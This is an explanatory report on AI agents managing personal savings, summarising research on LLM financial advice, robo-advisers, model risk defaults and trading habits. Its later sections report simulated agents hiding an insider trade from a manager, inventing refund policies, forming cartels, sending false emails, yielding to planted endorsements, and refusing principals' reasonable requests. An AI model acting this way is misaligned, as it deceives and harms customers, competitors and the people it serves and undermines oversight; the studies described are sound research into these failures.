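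In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write three prompts to a language model: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend in the coming year, and one asking how to invest. They kept the 952 people whose answers were specific enough and did not look AI-written. The descriptions averaged 43 words and the two requests 27 words each. Only 34% of the descriptions mentioned a dollar amount.

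The researchers simulated 1,000 lives from age 22, each starting with no savings, to see where the resulting advice would lead. Each year, the program draws a prompt from a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces its figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, answers in at most 200 words. A smaller model turns the answer into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of asset: safe assets, diversified share funds, single companies, and a group that includes crypto and gold. The program then draws the year's investment returns and any change in job or income, and puts the new balances into the next year's prompt. GPT-5.2 has no memory of its earlier advice.

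In one example, a 25-year-old respondent earned about $75,000 and wanted to go out more without sacrificing their savings. The program gave this respondent's prompt to a simulated 26-year-old with an income of $68,810 and savings of $24,380. GPT-5.2 suggested keeping three to six months of expenses in an emergency fund and investing perhaps 15–25% of gross pay. The smaller model converted this advice into $5,400 for safe assets and $12,445 for share funds.

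The respondent had not asked about an emergency fund. Liquidity, or how easily a person can get at their money, came up in 84% of the model's answers but in 6% of the prompts. So the model often adds an aim that people forget to mention, at least when they ask for advice on their finances as a whole.

The researchers then repeated the simulation with prompts from one group of respondents at a time, keeping job losses and market returns the same. Prompts from people with low financial literacy led to 4.1% ($46,000) less wealth at age 60 than prompts from people with high literacy. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) gives 4.11% and "nearly $50,000", which come from an earlier version of the paper. The low-literacy group is broad because it includes everyone who got at least one of five test questions wrong.

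The gap arose mainly because the low-literacy group held less in shares, by an average of 1.64 percentage points between the ages of 22 and 60, though the model advised this group to save slightly more. It's not clear that the advice served them worse. Average wealth at 60 rises with the amount a person holds in shares, so judging advice by it favours risk, as an instruction to maximise returns does. A smaller holding might suit people with lower scores if they also had less secure jobs or disliked losses more. The result shows that the way people write changes the advice they get, but it doesn't show how far the change goes against their wishes.

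Prompts from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% ($100,000) less wealth than prompts from people who had, almost entirely because the model advised them to save less.

The model's recommendations also varied with the writer's stated and actual gender. Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. With the rest of the text unchanged, the female label lowered the recommended holding of diversified share funds by 0.54 percentage points in that year. Prompts written by women lowered it by another 0.96 points, whichever label they carried.

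For one person in one year, chance matters more than any of these differences. When the researchers sent the same prompt five times, the recommended share in stocks had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. But over forty years of advice, this random variation largely averages out and a consistent gap of one or two points remains.

Better prompts helped in some ways. With the respondents' own prompts, simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending by roughly half, about as much as their income had fallen, even though they had savings for this situation. The researchers wrote another prompt that gave full details of the person's finances, listed assumptions about the markets, and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. With this prompt, spending fell by less and recovered sooner. Adding only the missing figures to the respondents'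 prompts made little difference, so the improvement probably came from a better description of the task. Neither kind of prompt got the model to rebalance the portfolio after share prices moved.

### Words against choices

Instead of asking people what they want (their stated preferences, in economics), an agent could look at what they have chosen before (their revealed preferences). In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two in a lottery experiment with 147 US adults.

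Each subject first made 13 choices between two lotteries, knowing the prizes and their chances. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could look at their 13 choices while writing it. After that, they chose between the lotteries in 13 new, similar pairs. The researchers gave the earlier choices to one agent and the prompt to another, and counted how often each correctly predicted the subject's choices in the new pairs. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The agents' decisions could determine the subject's bonus, so subjects had a reason to write carefully.

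The results were as follows.

| What the prediction was based on | New choices predicted correctly | Out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 6.5 |
| The subject's written prompt | 71% | 9.2 |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the subject's choices | 74% | 9.6 |
| The subject's 13 earlier choices | 75% | 9.8 |
| A standard economic model fitted to those choices | 76% | 9.9 |

Both agents did much better than random guessing, and they differed by 4 percentage points, or about half a question in 13. Random guessing is easy to beat, though, because in two of the 13 pairs one lottery was clearly better for almost anybody. On the five hardest pairs, the difference between the agents was not statistically significant.

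People seem to have trouble putting their preferences into words. The subjects' prompts correctly predicted only 69% of the choices the subjects had already made and could look up while writing. When Ellis and Huang gave Claude the same choices and writing instructions, it produced prompts that worked nearly as well as the choices themselves. Text can therefore carry most of the information if it is written well. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its prompts did no better than the subjects' own.

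### A preference that is hard to write down

Some of the questions test for a pattern that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Two of them were:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | $3 for certain | 80% chance of $4 |
| Question B | 25% chance of $3 | 20% chance of $4 |

Question B is question A with every chance divided by four. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, a person gives each prize a value u and picks the option with the higher average value. If they take the certain $3 in question A, then

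u($3) > 0.8 × u($4)

assuming that winning nothing has a value of zero. Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × u($3) > 0.2 × u($4)

so they should also take the safer option in question B. Many people instead take the certain $3 in A and the 20% chance of $4 in B. They value certainty for its own sake, and once certainty is no longer on offer they go for the bigger prize.

Such a person might write "I prefer the safer option", which describes their choice in question A but not in question B. No value of γ describes them either, because γ belongs to the same theory. In the experiment, 76% of subjects showed this pattern or a related one at least once. For the other 24%, the prompt-based and choice-based agents were equally accurate. Each additional instance of such a pattern lowered the prompt-based agent's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points and the choice-based agent's by 2.2.

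### When the agent has both, and when the person must choose

An agent given both the prompt and the choices got 72% right, compared with 75% for an agent given only the choices. The two sources led to different predictions in a quarter of cases. In those cases, Claude followed the prompt 66% of the time, although the choices were more often correct. GPT-5.4 followed the prompt 52% of the time and was almost as accurate with both sources as with the choices alone.

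A trading agent with access to the account's history may be in a similar position. If the mandate is "maximise returns" and ten years of transactions show a cautious investor, the agent has to choose which to follow. Ellis and Huang point out that giving priority to the explicit instruction has a safety advantage, because the agent does not overrule the person based on an inference. The drawback is that a badly worded mandate can outweigh good evidence about what the person wants.

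The subjects also had to decide whether the agent with their choices or the agent with their prompt would act for them. About 65% picked an agent that did at least as well as the other one. Among those who picked the agent with their prompt, only about half did, no better than chance. These subjects expected the prompt to beat their choices by 7.3 percentage points on average, but it did 4.1 points worse. Of all the subjects, 77% mentioned the AI's ability when explaining their decision, and only 50% mentioned their own ability to communicate.

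This looks worse than it is. The two agents differed by only about half a question on average, so luck must have strongly influenced which one did better for a particular subject. Even someone who knew the study's results would often have picked the wrong agent.

### How much lotteries reveal about savings

A gap of four percentage points on lotteries can't be converted into a sum of money. Most prizes were below $10, and in four of the five harder questions in the second set, the average values of the two lotteries differed by 36 cents or less. A wrong prediction about such lotteries costs almost nothing, but an agent that puts the wrong proportion of someone's savings in shares may repeat the mistake for decades.

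The risk aversion that people show with small prizes doesn't carry over to their savings. Ellis and Huang estimated a γ for each subject. For 82% of them it was between 0 and 1, and the median in that group was 0.35. At that median, with the market figures used earlier, Merton's rule would put about 441% of a person's wealth in shares. Presumably few of the subjects would want that. The estimate treats the prize as nearly all the subject's money, so it isn't suitable for setting a portfolio's risk. The γ that best fits GPT-5.2's advice in the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues is 5.3, about fifteen times that median. The two numbers come from different people, tasks and models, but an agent could find either in the literature and use it.

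The experiment's design also favours agents that learn from choices, because it scores them against the subject's further choices. If a subject misunderstands a type of lottery both times, an agent that copies the mistake scores higher than one that follows a sensible written rule. This matters a great deal with real savings. A third of the respondents in the MIT survey owned no shares, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. An agent that learned only from their accounts would infer that they wanted to avoid shares and keep almost no reserve. Some may have wanted that, but others had probably never got round to investing or could not afford to save.

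A person's trading history also can't show that they have just decided to buy a flat, whereas one short sentence, "I need $40,000 next September", is enough to settle most of the portfolio. Ellis and Huang's lotteries have no purpose or date, so they leave out the kind of information that words convey best. Their results are a reason to infer a person's attitude to risk from choices, where good ones exist, but to ask the person what the money is for.

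### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

Robo-advisers are automated services that manage a client's portfolio. They usually ask some factual questions, about age, income and when the client needs the money, and some about attitudes, such as what the client would do if the portfolio fell by 20%. The software adds up the answers into a score and uses it to choose one of several ready-made portfolios. It then buys the funds in that portfolio and rebalances them from time to time.

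Suppose a questionnaire has five questions worth 1 to 5 points each. The lowest total, 5, gives a portfolio with 20% in shares, and each further point adds 4 percentage points, up to 100% for a total of 25. A client who needs her money in a year gets 1 point for her time horizon, but she gets 14 points for the other four answers because she has a steady job and stays calm when markets fall. Her total of 15 puts 60% of her money in shares. With the longest horizon and the same other answers, she would have 76% in shares, so needing the money in a year lowers her allocation to shares by only 16 percentage points.

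If she has $50,000 and needs $48,000 for the purchase, she has about a 15% chance of falling short, under the same return assumptions as the earlier deposit example. The safe asset alone would have given her $52,000. She answered every question correctly, but in the score her calm temperament offset the fact that she couldn't afford a loss. A better design scores a person's ability and willingness to bear losses separately and uses the lower score.

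Answers to the attitude questions also depend on how the question presents the risk. In *Can AI Replace Your Financial Adviser?*, a co-author of the economist Richard Thaler recalls an experiment in which people divided long-term savings between stocks and other assets. Those who saw a chart of one-year returns put 40% in stocks, and those who saw long-term returns put in 90%. With the market figures used above, Merton's rule would give the first group a γ of 3.9 and the second a γ of 1.7. The γ that a service calculates from such answers therefore depends partly on which chart it shows.

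Ellis and Huang's results also suggest a limit on how reliable a questionnaire can be. Their subjects made real choices for money and faced very similar questions within the same half-hour, yet their first set of answers predicted only about three-quarters of the second. A typical risk questionnaire is unlikely to be more reliable, because people answering it consider imaginary losses and are paid nothing for honest answers, and their answers may stay on file for years.

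In November 2021, US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff published the results of a series of examinations of robo-advisers. Nearly all of the firms received a deficiency letter, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Division of Examinations Staff Issues Risk Alert for Advisers*. The problems included inadequate procedures for deciding whether advice is in each client's best interest, according to Mondaq's *SEC Observes Compliance Deficiencies in Digital Investment Advisory Services*. A deficiency letter can also concern marketing or registration, so the number of letters doesn't show how many clients had the wrong portfolio.

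### What a clarifying question is worth

A language model can ask follow-up questions that a fixed form does not contain. The earlier deposit example illustrates roughly how much one such question might help. Two principals each have $50,000 and a year to wait. One needs $40,000 and the other $60,000, and both tell their agent to "maximise returns". Suppose the agent knows the two cases are equally likely, but not which one it faces.

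| What the agent does | Chance of success if the goal is $40,000 | Chance of success if the goal is $60,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts 39% in shares | almost 100% | 2% | 51% |
| Puts 100% in shares | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| Puts 200% in shares | 83% | 43% | 63% |
| Asks first, then picks the best of these | almost 100% | 43% | 72% |

The best guess among the portfolios in the table is the one with the most borrowing, which gives the principal who needs $40,000 a 17% chance of losing the house. Asking "How much do you need, and when?" removes nearly all of that risk without making the other principal worse off. A more accurate forecast of share prices would also help, but it is much harder to get than an answer to this question.

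This calculation assumes that the agent asks the right question and that the principal knows the answer. People usually know when they plan to buy a house, but they are much less sure how they would feel about a 30% loss. The experiment with the charts suggests that the agent could push them towards either answer by the way it asks. An agent should therefore ask about facts first and treat a stated attitude to risk as a rough guide.

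Direct evidence on such questions in finance is thin. Ellis and Huang cite a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, which found that language models learn people's preferences better when they can interact with them, and a 2025 study by Huang and others, which used language models to decide which preferences to ask auction bidders about. Neither study involved personal savings. The more recent studies of AI financial advisers that Choukhmane and colleagues discuss mostly use personas and scenarios written by researchers, and examine whether the model can infer an investor's preferences. In Choukhmane and colleagues' own simulation, the model had to give advice immediately, every year, based on a single message. Some of the differences between groups might shrink if the model could first ask for missing information, but the study can't show by how much.

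A provider that wants new accounts to start trading quickly also has a commercial reason to accept "grow my savings" and let the agent begin without asking more. Each question delays the first trade, and some customers will give up before they reach it.

### Terms that serve the provider

The provider's influence can go further than leaving a question out. In June 2022 the SEC charged three investment adviser subsidiaries of Charles Schwab, a large US broker, over their robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. Clients answered questions and received a portfolio of funds that always included some cash. Between March 2015 and November 2018, the firm's disclosures stated that a "disciplined" method determined the amount of cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the firm's own analyses showed that the cash allocation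 would be less profitable for clients under most market conditions. Schwab profited from the cash because its affiliated bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

Suppose 10% of a $50,000 account is in cash that pays 0.5% a year, the bank earns 2.5% on that cash, and the rest of the portfolio has an expected return of 5%. The provider makes $100 a year from the difference between the two cash rates. The client gives up $225 a year in expected return in exchange for slightly less risk, and has little reason to notice because no fee appears on the statement.

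The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle the charges. NYU (2022) lists $45.9 million of this as disgorgement (giving up improper gains) and $135 million as a civil penalty. The remaining $6 million or so is interest. In its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*, Charles Schwab neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and noted that the SEC's order acknowledged the company had addressed the matters years earlier. The charges concerned what Schwab had told its clients, so a provider that clearly discloses a large cash holding may be free to keep it.

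If the SEC's account is right, the algorithm worked as its designers intended, but its objective was misspecified. A more capable algorithm would have chosen better funds for the rest of the portfolio and left the cash where it was. Clients could not have fixed the problem by answering the questionnaire more carefully, because the cash requirement did not come from their answers.

SEC staff warned in their 2021 alert that a robo-adviser programmed to act on conflicts of interest may harm its clients. Agents that run on language models offer more places for such a conflict. A broker that earns money on each transaction benefits if its agents trade often, and it may write the standing instructions that the model reads before the customer's own. Firms also benefit when the model suggests their products. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, Vanguard's products appeared in 7% of the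 answers, while fewer than 3% of respondents had named any specific fund or share. There is no evidence that anyone paid for these mentions, and cheap index funds are a sensible suggestion for most savers. But a customer can't tell from such an answer whether the product was suggested for their benefit or the provider's.

Schwab's clients had some protection because the subsidiaries were registered investment advisers and owed them a fiduciary duty. If a broker treats an agent as the customer's own tool rather than a source of advice, the customer may find it harder to make the same complaint.

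## What models do when given a financial goal

The language model fills the gaps in a mandate such as "grow my savings" with patterns from its training. As a result, it may be more cautious or bolder than the principal wants, and in some experiments its behaviour harmed other people.

### A bot that kept buying large companies

Jake Nesler, a 29-year-old software engineer in Pennsylvania, wanted an agent that would trade the way he did while he was at work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, he spent two and a half weeks teaching Anthropic's Claude how he thought about risk, when to buy and how much, then let it trade in a simulated brokerage account with $100,000. The bot kept choosing shares of large, well-established companies and other S&P 500 stocks, which rarely move much in a week. Nesler had to override it repeatedly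 to get the riskier trades he wanted.

After these changes the bot gained about 7% in 30 days, compared with about 4.5% for the S&P 500, but had drawdowns of up to 22%. On $100,000, that is a gain of about $2,500 over the index and a largest drawdown of roughly $22,000. Nesler said anybody could make such a profit by luck with options, and he wasn't ready to recommend giving the bot real money.

The Los Angeles Times attributes the caution to training, because a model that has processed a vast amount of financial advice tends to behave like the average adviser. This is plausible, but the article describes one user and one month of simulated trading, and Nesler's own lessons about risk may have contributed to the caution. The bot also wasn't always cautious. In its first week it lost money on several speculative trades, and in another trial it lost all of the roughly $30 Nesler gave it to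 bet on Kalshi, a prediction market.

Whether this default is too cautious depends on the person the agent is acting for. It didn't suit Nesler, who wanted risk and had nothing at stake. But for someone who needed the $100,000 for a house next year, even the blue-chip stocks would have been too risky.

### What models assume about an unknown investor

Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) measured such defaults more systematically in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*. They gave a seven-question risk questionnaire from Charles Schwab 100 times each to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. The prompt described the person only as "an individual investor". GPT-4o's average risk score was 24.7, which the questionnaire classes as moderately aggressive. Gemini averaged 20.0 and Llama 19.7, both moderate. Gemini's answers were consistent throughout, while GPT-4o's varied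 the most.

All three models assumed that the investor had plenty of time, and chose an investment period of five years or less in only 7 of the 300 runs. A principal who types "grow my savings" but needs the money for a deposit in a year would therefore get a default plan with too long an investment period, even if it matches her attitude to risk.

A few words about the person changed the answers far more than the choice of model did. Average risk scores were between 9 and 11 when the prompt described a "risk-averse" individual, and between 34 and 39 when it described a "risk-seeking" one. Some adjustments went beyond the prompt. For the risk-seeking person, Gemini also shortened the period over which the money would be spent after withdrawals began, although risk tolerance doesn't determine how long the money has to last. For a person with no investing experience, the three models scored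 between 5 and 10. Part of that drop is automatic, because the questionnaire asks about knowledge and past investments.

Models don't seem to have a single attitude to risk across tasks, so their answers to a questionnaire may not match how they trade. In an auction experiment in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models given no instruction about risk set almost the same minimum prices as models told to be risk-averse. But *TrustTrade* (2026) describes large models such as GPT-5 and Grok-4 as aggressive traders. In its full-allocation setting, they earned about 30% on average, with maximum drawdowns of about 12%. The drawdown figure alone is weak evidence of aggression, since a person who just holds a share index can expect a drawdown that large in many years.

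One explanation is that the type of task influences how a model behaves. A request for advice resembles the cautious material that advisers publish, while a request to trade resembles what traders write. The comparison can't confirm this because it involves different models and markets. If the explanation is right, a customer could get a careful plan when she asks a chatbot about her savings and a much riskier portfolio when she connects the same model to her account.

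### Selling winners and following trends

Models also have trading habits that can cost money whatever the principal's attitude to risk. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built a simulated market for a single stock, where all the traders were language models. They used 14 models, and most of the sessions they describe had 20 copies of one model trading with each other. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and was told to maximise its earnings over 20 rounds. Cash earned 5% a round and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0, averaging 0.7, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 in every round. The agents had enough information to work this out.

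The agents were more likely to sell when the price was above their average purchase price than when it was below. Economists call this the disposition effect, and it is common among human investors. It can raise an investor's tax bill. Suppose an agent has to raise $1,000 and holds two shares worth $1,000 each, one bought for $800 and the other for $1,200. If the principal pays 24% on short-term gains, selling the first share costs her $48 in tax. Selling the second saves her $48 if she has other short-term gains to offset with the $200 loss. If the two shares have the same prospects, the agent should sell the one bought for $1,200.

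The experiment may exaggerate this habit. Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of the agents' initial shares at 14, which was also what the shares were worth. An agent that bought no more shares therefore showed a "gain" exactly when the market price was above 14, and selling was then the right decision. The habit remained after they allowed for each agent's price forecasts, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

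The agents also expected recent price changes to continue. After a 10% price rise, their forecast for the return over the next ten rounds was about 6 percentage points higher, other things being equal. Such a forecast might correctly predict other trend-followers' behavior over a round or two, but it was a mistake over ten rounds because average prices rose above 14 early on and later fell back.

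The size of this effect depended on the model. In markets run entirely by GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B, prices were typically about 10 units away from the true value of 14. With DeepSeek V3 or Llama 3.3 70B, they were almost exactly right. The two Llama models are successive versions from the same developer, so a provider that updates an agent's model may change how the agent trades even if its mandate stays the same. Ouyang and Sui also found that prompts discouraging particular habits shrank the bubbles, while prompts encouraging those habits enlarged them.

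By the test introduced earlier, these habits reflect a lack of skill. An agent that overpays for a share earns less than it could, so a more capable agent with the same instruction would not overpay.

### Bets, targets and bankruptcy

The wording of a goal can also make a model gamble. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six small or older models play a slot machine, starting each game with $100. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the player lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet, and not betting at all gave the highest expected balance.

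The researchers tried every combination of five additions to the prompt: an instruction to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint that a hidden pattern might exist, the size of the payout, and the chance of winning. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the rest the model could bet anything from $5 to $100. With fixed bets, between 0% and 3% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models chose their own bets, this rose to between 5% and 72%. The instructions to set a target and to maximise reward increased bankruptcies more than the hint about a pattern or the chance of winning did.

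A second game isolates the effect of these two instructions. In each round, the model could stop or choose one of three gambles. In the version for the two open models, every gamble lost 10% of the stake on average. One paid 1.8 times the stake half the time, another 3.6 times a quarter of the time, and the third 9 times a tenth of the time. The table shows the share of games that ended in bankruptcy. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash have their own column because some of the GPT models' replies were cut off before the final decision.

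| Addition to the prompt | All six models | Claude and Gemini only |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 19% | 34% |
| Maximise the reward | about 19% | 39% |
| Set your own target | about 36% | 53% |
| Both | about 36% | 57% |

Setting a target nearly doubled the overall bankruptcy rate, while the instruction to maximise had little or no effect in this game. A target added 33 percentage points to the rate for GPT-4o mini but only 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the difference for Gemma 2 9B could easily be due to chance.

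The models also chose the highest-variance gamble more often when they had a target, in 38–42% of decisions compared with 26–32% without one. A target can make this choice sensible, although Lee and colleagues treat it as a sign of gambling-like behaviour. Suppose an agent starts with $100, has a target of $900 and can stake everything. If it stakes everything on the riskiest gamble, it has a 10% chance of reaching the target. With the safest gamble, it would have to stake everything and win four times in a row, and its chance would be about 6%. The principal who needed to turn $50,000 into $60,000 had a similar reason to borrow.

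That defence fails when the model keeps raising its target. With the target instruction, the models raised their target during play in almost half the games, compared with 11–17% without it. A person who needs $60,000 for a house stops taking risks when she has it, but a model that reaches $60,000 and then aims for $80,000 has no such stopping point, so the target only encourages it to keep betting.

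Another experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B, helps explain why letting models choose their bets was so dangerous. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when it had to bet $70 every round, 5% when it picked one bet and kept it, and 85% when it could pick a new bet each round. With a fixed bet, it usually stopped after its first loss, but when it could change the bet, it played for about 16 rounds. A trading agent that chooses the size of every order is closer to the last case. Whether it allows for volatility when sizing orders also depends on the software around the model, which the next section covers.

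These games lose money on average, unlike a broad share index over long periods. They resemble frequent trading in options or short-lived crypto tokens, where costs can easily exceed any advantage the agent has. The models were also weak by the standards of late 2026, but a more precise goal helped even them. An explicit instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting. "Double my money" is probably a worse instruction than asking for the highest expected return and setting a limit on losses.

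### How a profit goal changes the view of a risk

A goal can affect how a model judges the facts, as well as what it does about them. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) asked eight models to review documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each document contained an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from one of the company's experts. In one, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that four was still below the threshold for telling the board.

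Each trial used one of three sets of instructions. The first stated no objective. The second added that the model's main objective was to maximise the company's profitability, and that it should avoid both reporting routine matters and missing serious ones. The third also listed the costs of each kind of mistake. Under each set of instructions, eight models were tested 50 times on each of three documents, for a total of 1,200 trials per set. Three language models judged the answers. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the eight models tested, but the panel's verdicts broadly agreed with those of two human reviewers on a sample of 100.

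The profit objective increased the share of answers that accepted the reassurance by 6.8 percentage points and reduced the share that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. Listing the costs on both sides raised that second share only to 66.0%. The models nearly always mentioned the risk in their reasoning. With the profit objective, they more often used a financial argument to dismiss it, and they rated the same facts as less severe.

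With a profit objective, OpenAI's o4-mini accepted the reassurance about 21 points more often and DeepSeek-R1 about 12, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 barely changed. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when it had to reason at greater length.

So then compared different objectives with four of the models, without the extra sentences about reporting too much or too little.

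| Objective | Change in answers that accepted the reassurance | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise growth | +9.7 points | 0.003 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 points | 0.011 |
| Sound business judgement | +7.2 points | 0.027 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 points | 0.051 |
| Safety only | +0.6 points | 0.93 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the objective had no effect. Adding safety to the profit objective may have helped slightly, but the two results are too close to tell apart.

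So argues that the last row shows a failure of alignment. If the models were merely following instructions, he reasons, a safety objective should have made them more cautious, and it didn't. A simpler explanation is that the models may already give safety a lot of weight by default, so telling them to do so adds little. The estimate is also uncertain by six points or more in either direction, so caution may have increased modestly. The comparison does show that merely having an objective doesn't make models dismiss warnings.

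The documents were deliberately ambiguous, and according to So, a competent reviewer could reasonably have decided either way. A single answer that accepts the reassurance is therefore not necessarily wrong. The problem for a principal is that the goal she chooses affects which warnings reach her, and she has no reason to expect that.

### A simulated year in business

Longer simulations show how agents treat other people when profit is the goal. In an early example from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated firm that pressured it to perform. The model traded on an insider tip and hid the reason for the trade from its manager.

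Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on business tasks, to have 20 models run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes the study, which was still under peer review. Each agent began with $500 and had to find suppliers, set prices and handle complaints. The agents were told to maximize profit, and their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. Some refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation, and some invented company policies to avoid accepting returns. Three formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member found another charging less than the agreed price.

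The agents' handling of refunds is a clear case of misspecification. The agents paid $2 a day to operate, plus a fee for the text they processed, so even considering a complaint cost money. In their reasoning logs, they went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without review. An owner who cares about her customers would object, but under the stated objective, a refund was only an expense.

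*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) measured how often competing agents sent misaligned emails, using 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years involving 13 models. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. About 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and the rate for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. False claims made up about 65% of the misaligned emails and collusion about 21%. Models that earned more when they ran a business alone were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails.

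Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it deliberately for profit. The emails support this better for collusion than for false claims. Li and colleagues had reasoning records for 218 misaligned emails, and only 33 of these records confirmed a bad intention, mostly in cases of collusion. The main analysis found no confirmed bad intention in 131 cases of false claims. The records were only summaries, so the true number may be higher. Many of the false claims concerned past payments that the agents could have looked up in their bank records, and often they had looked recently and still got it wrong. The two studies draw on the same set of simulations, so they don't independently confirm each other.

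The odds that an email was misaligned fell by about 10% every 30 days, or roughly three-quarters over the year. Li and colleagues had expected a rise, because agents often become less coherent over long periods. Bankruptcies may explain part of the decline by removing some of the worst agents, but the rate also fell within individual agents. Perhaps the agents tested their competitors early and then settled into routines. This result covers only honesty towards competitors, and agents could still drift from their mandate in other ways.

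An agent was more likely to send a competitor a misaligned email if it had recently received one from that competitor or if its own stock was low. Falling revenue had no clear effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Every agent in these simulations had a profit goal, so there is no comparison group for estimating how much of the misconduct the goal caused. So's experiment had such a group, but it measured judgements about documents rather than a year of decisions.

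### From a company to a person's account

Both the vending simulations and So's main experiment concern companies. Most of the misconduct towards customers and competitors doesn't apply to a retail trading agent, which has no customers to deny refunds to and usually nobody to collude with. An account with $8,000 is also too small to influence the price of a large company's shares. The risk is greater for agents with wider access. A crypto bot with a social media account, like Lobstar Wilde, could raise the value of its holdings by misleading people about them.

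The effect on judgement is more likely to carry over. Suppose a company's auditor questions its accounts while its finance director says the matter is routine. This has the same structure as So's documents, and an agent instructed to maximise returns might take the warning less seriously than one without that instruction. The principal would then bear the loss. She might also hear about fewer of the warnings her agent finds, because telling her about the problem is the equivalent of telling the board.

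The evidence for this in finance is suggestive at best. The experiment was repeated in five other industries, including investment management, where the share of answers that accepted the reassurance rose from 66.7% to 76.7% with a profit objective. With 120 trials for each instruction, a difference of this size could be due to chance, but the share rose in all five industries, by an average of 12 percentage points. No version of the experiment involved an individual's savings.

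### False endorsements and urgency

A trading agent also reads material from people who want it to buy something. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep to the principal's interests when they read such material. In some scenarios, a model had to recommend a financial product to a user. The model was given the user's constraints, such as when they would need their money, but the material also contained invented endorsements and claims that the user had to act quickly. GPT-5.5 changed its recommendations in response, even though the user's constraints should have prevented this.

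Each scenario had a correct choice, based only on the genuine evidence and the user's constraints. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when the false material was present. The percentages combine financial advice with shopping and general information. Some of the wrong choices may be ordinary mistakes that the false material did not cause.

| Model | No extra help | Prompt about loyalty | After special training |
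|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 87% | not trained |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 83% | not trained |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 64% | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 73% | 66% |
| Marin 8B | 52% | 54% | 80% |

The strongest models did much better than the small ones, which suggests that capability helps against manipulation. But an error rate of 12–16% is high for an agent that might make thousands of decisions a month, if the material it reads is often this misleading. Telling the strongest models to be loyal made no useful difference. Special training helped the small models, but none matched GPT-5.5.

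Prompt injection, described in the first section, plants a command for the agent to obey. Here the false material is presented as evidence, so an agent that ignores commands from web pages can still act on it. An instruction to maximise returns may make this easier for a manipulator, because an invented forecast of high returns is directly relevant to that objective. If the mandate includes the date when the principal needs the money, the agent can check the claim against that date, but GPT-5.5's mistakes show that it may not do so reliably.

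An agent can also be too suspicious. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models in situations such as selling a used car, where a buyer tries to find out the seller's lowest price. Nine models failed in at most 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from the person they were working for. Changes that made a model less likely to reveal secrets also tended to make it refuse more. The tests didn't involve investing, but a trading agent has a similar conflict. It should ignore a stranger's claim that a sale is urgent and act at once when the person it works for has an urgent reason to sell.

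### Are the models playing a role?

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulations, where models may act as if they were characters in a story. Their training data contain many stories about reckless gamblers and ruthless executives. A prompt that places the model in a casino could lead it to continue such a story, in which case its bankruptcies would be weak evidence of how it would handle a real account.

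The objection is strongest for the vending simulations, which have no comparison group. Li and colleagues found that agents kept 57% of the promises to transfer money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 32% of those they made in neutral emails. The agents therefore often acted on what they wrote in misaligned emails, but this doesn't rule out role-play, because an agent playing a dishonest businessman would also carry out his plans.

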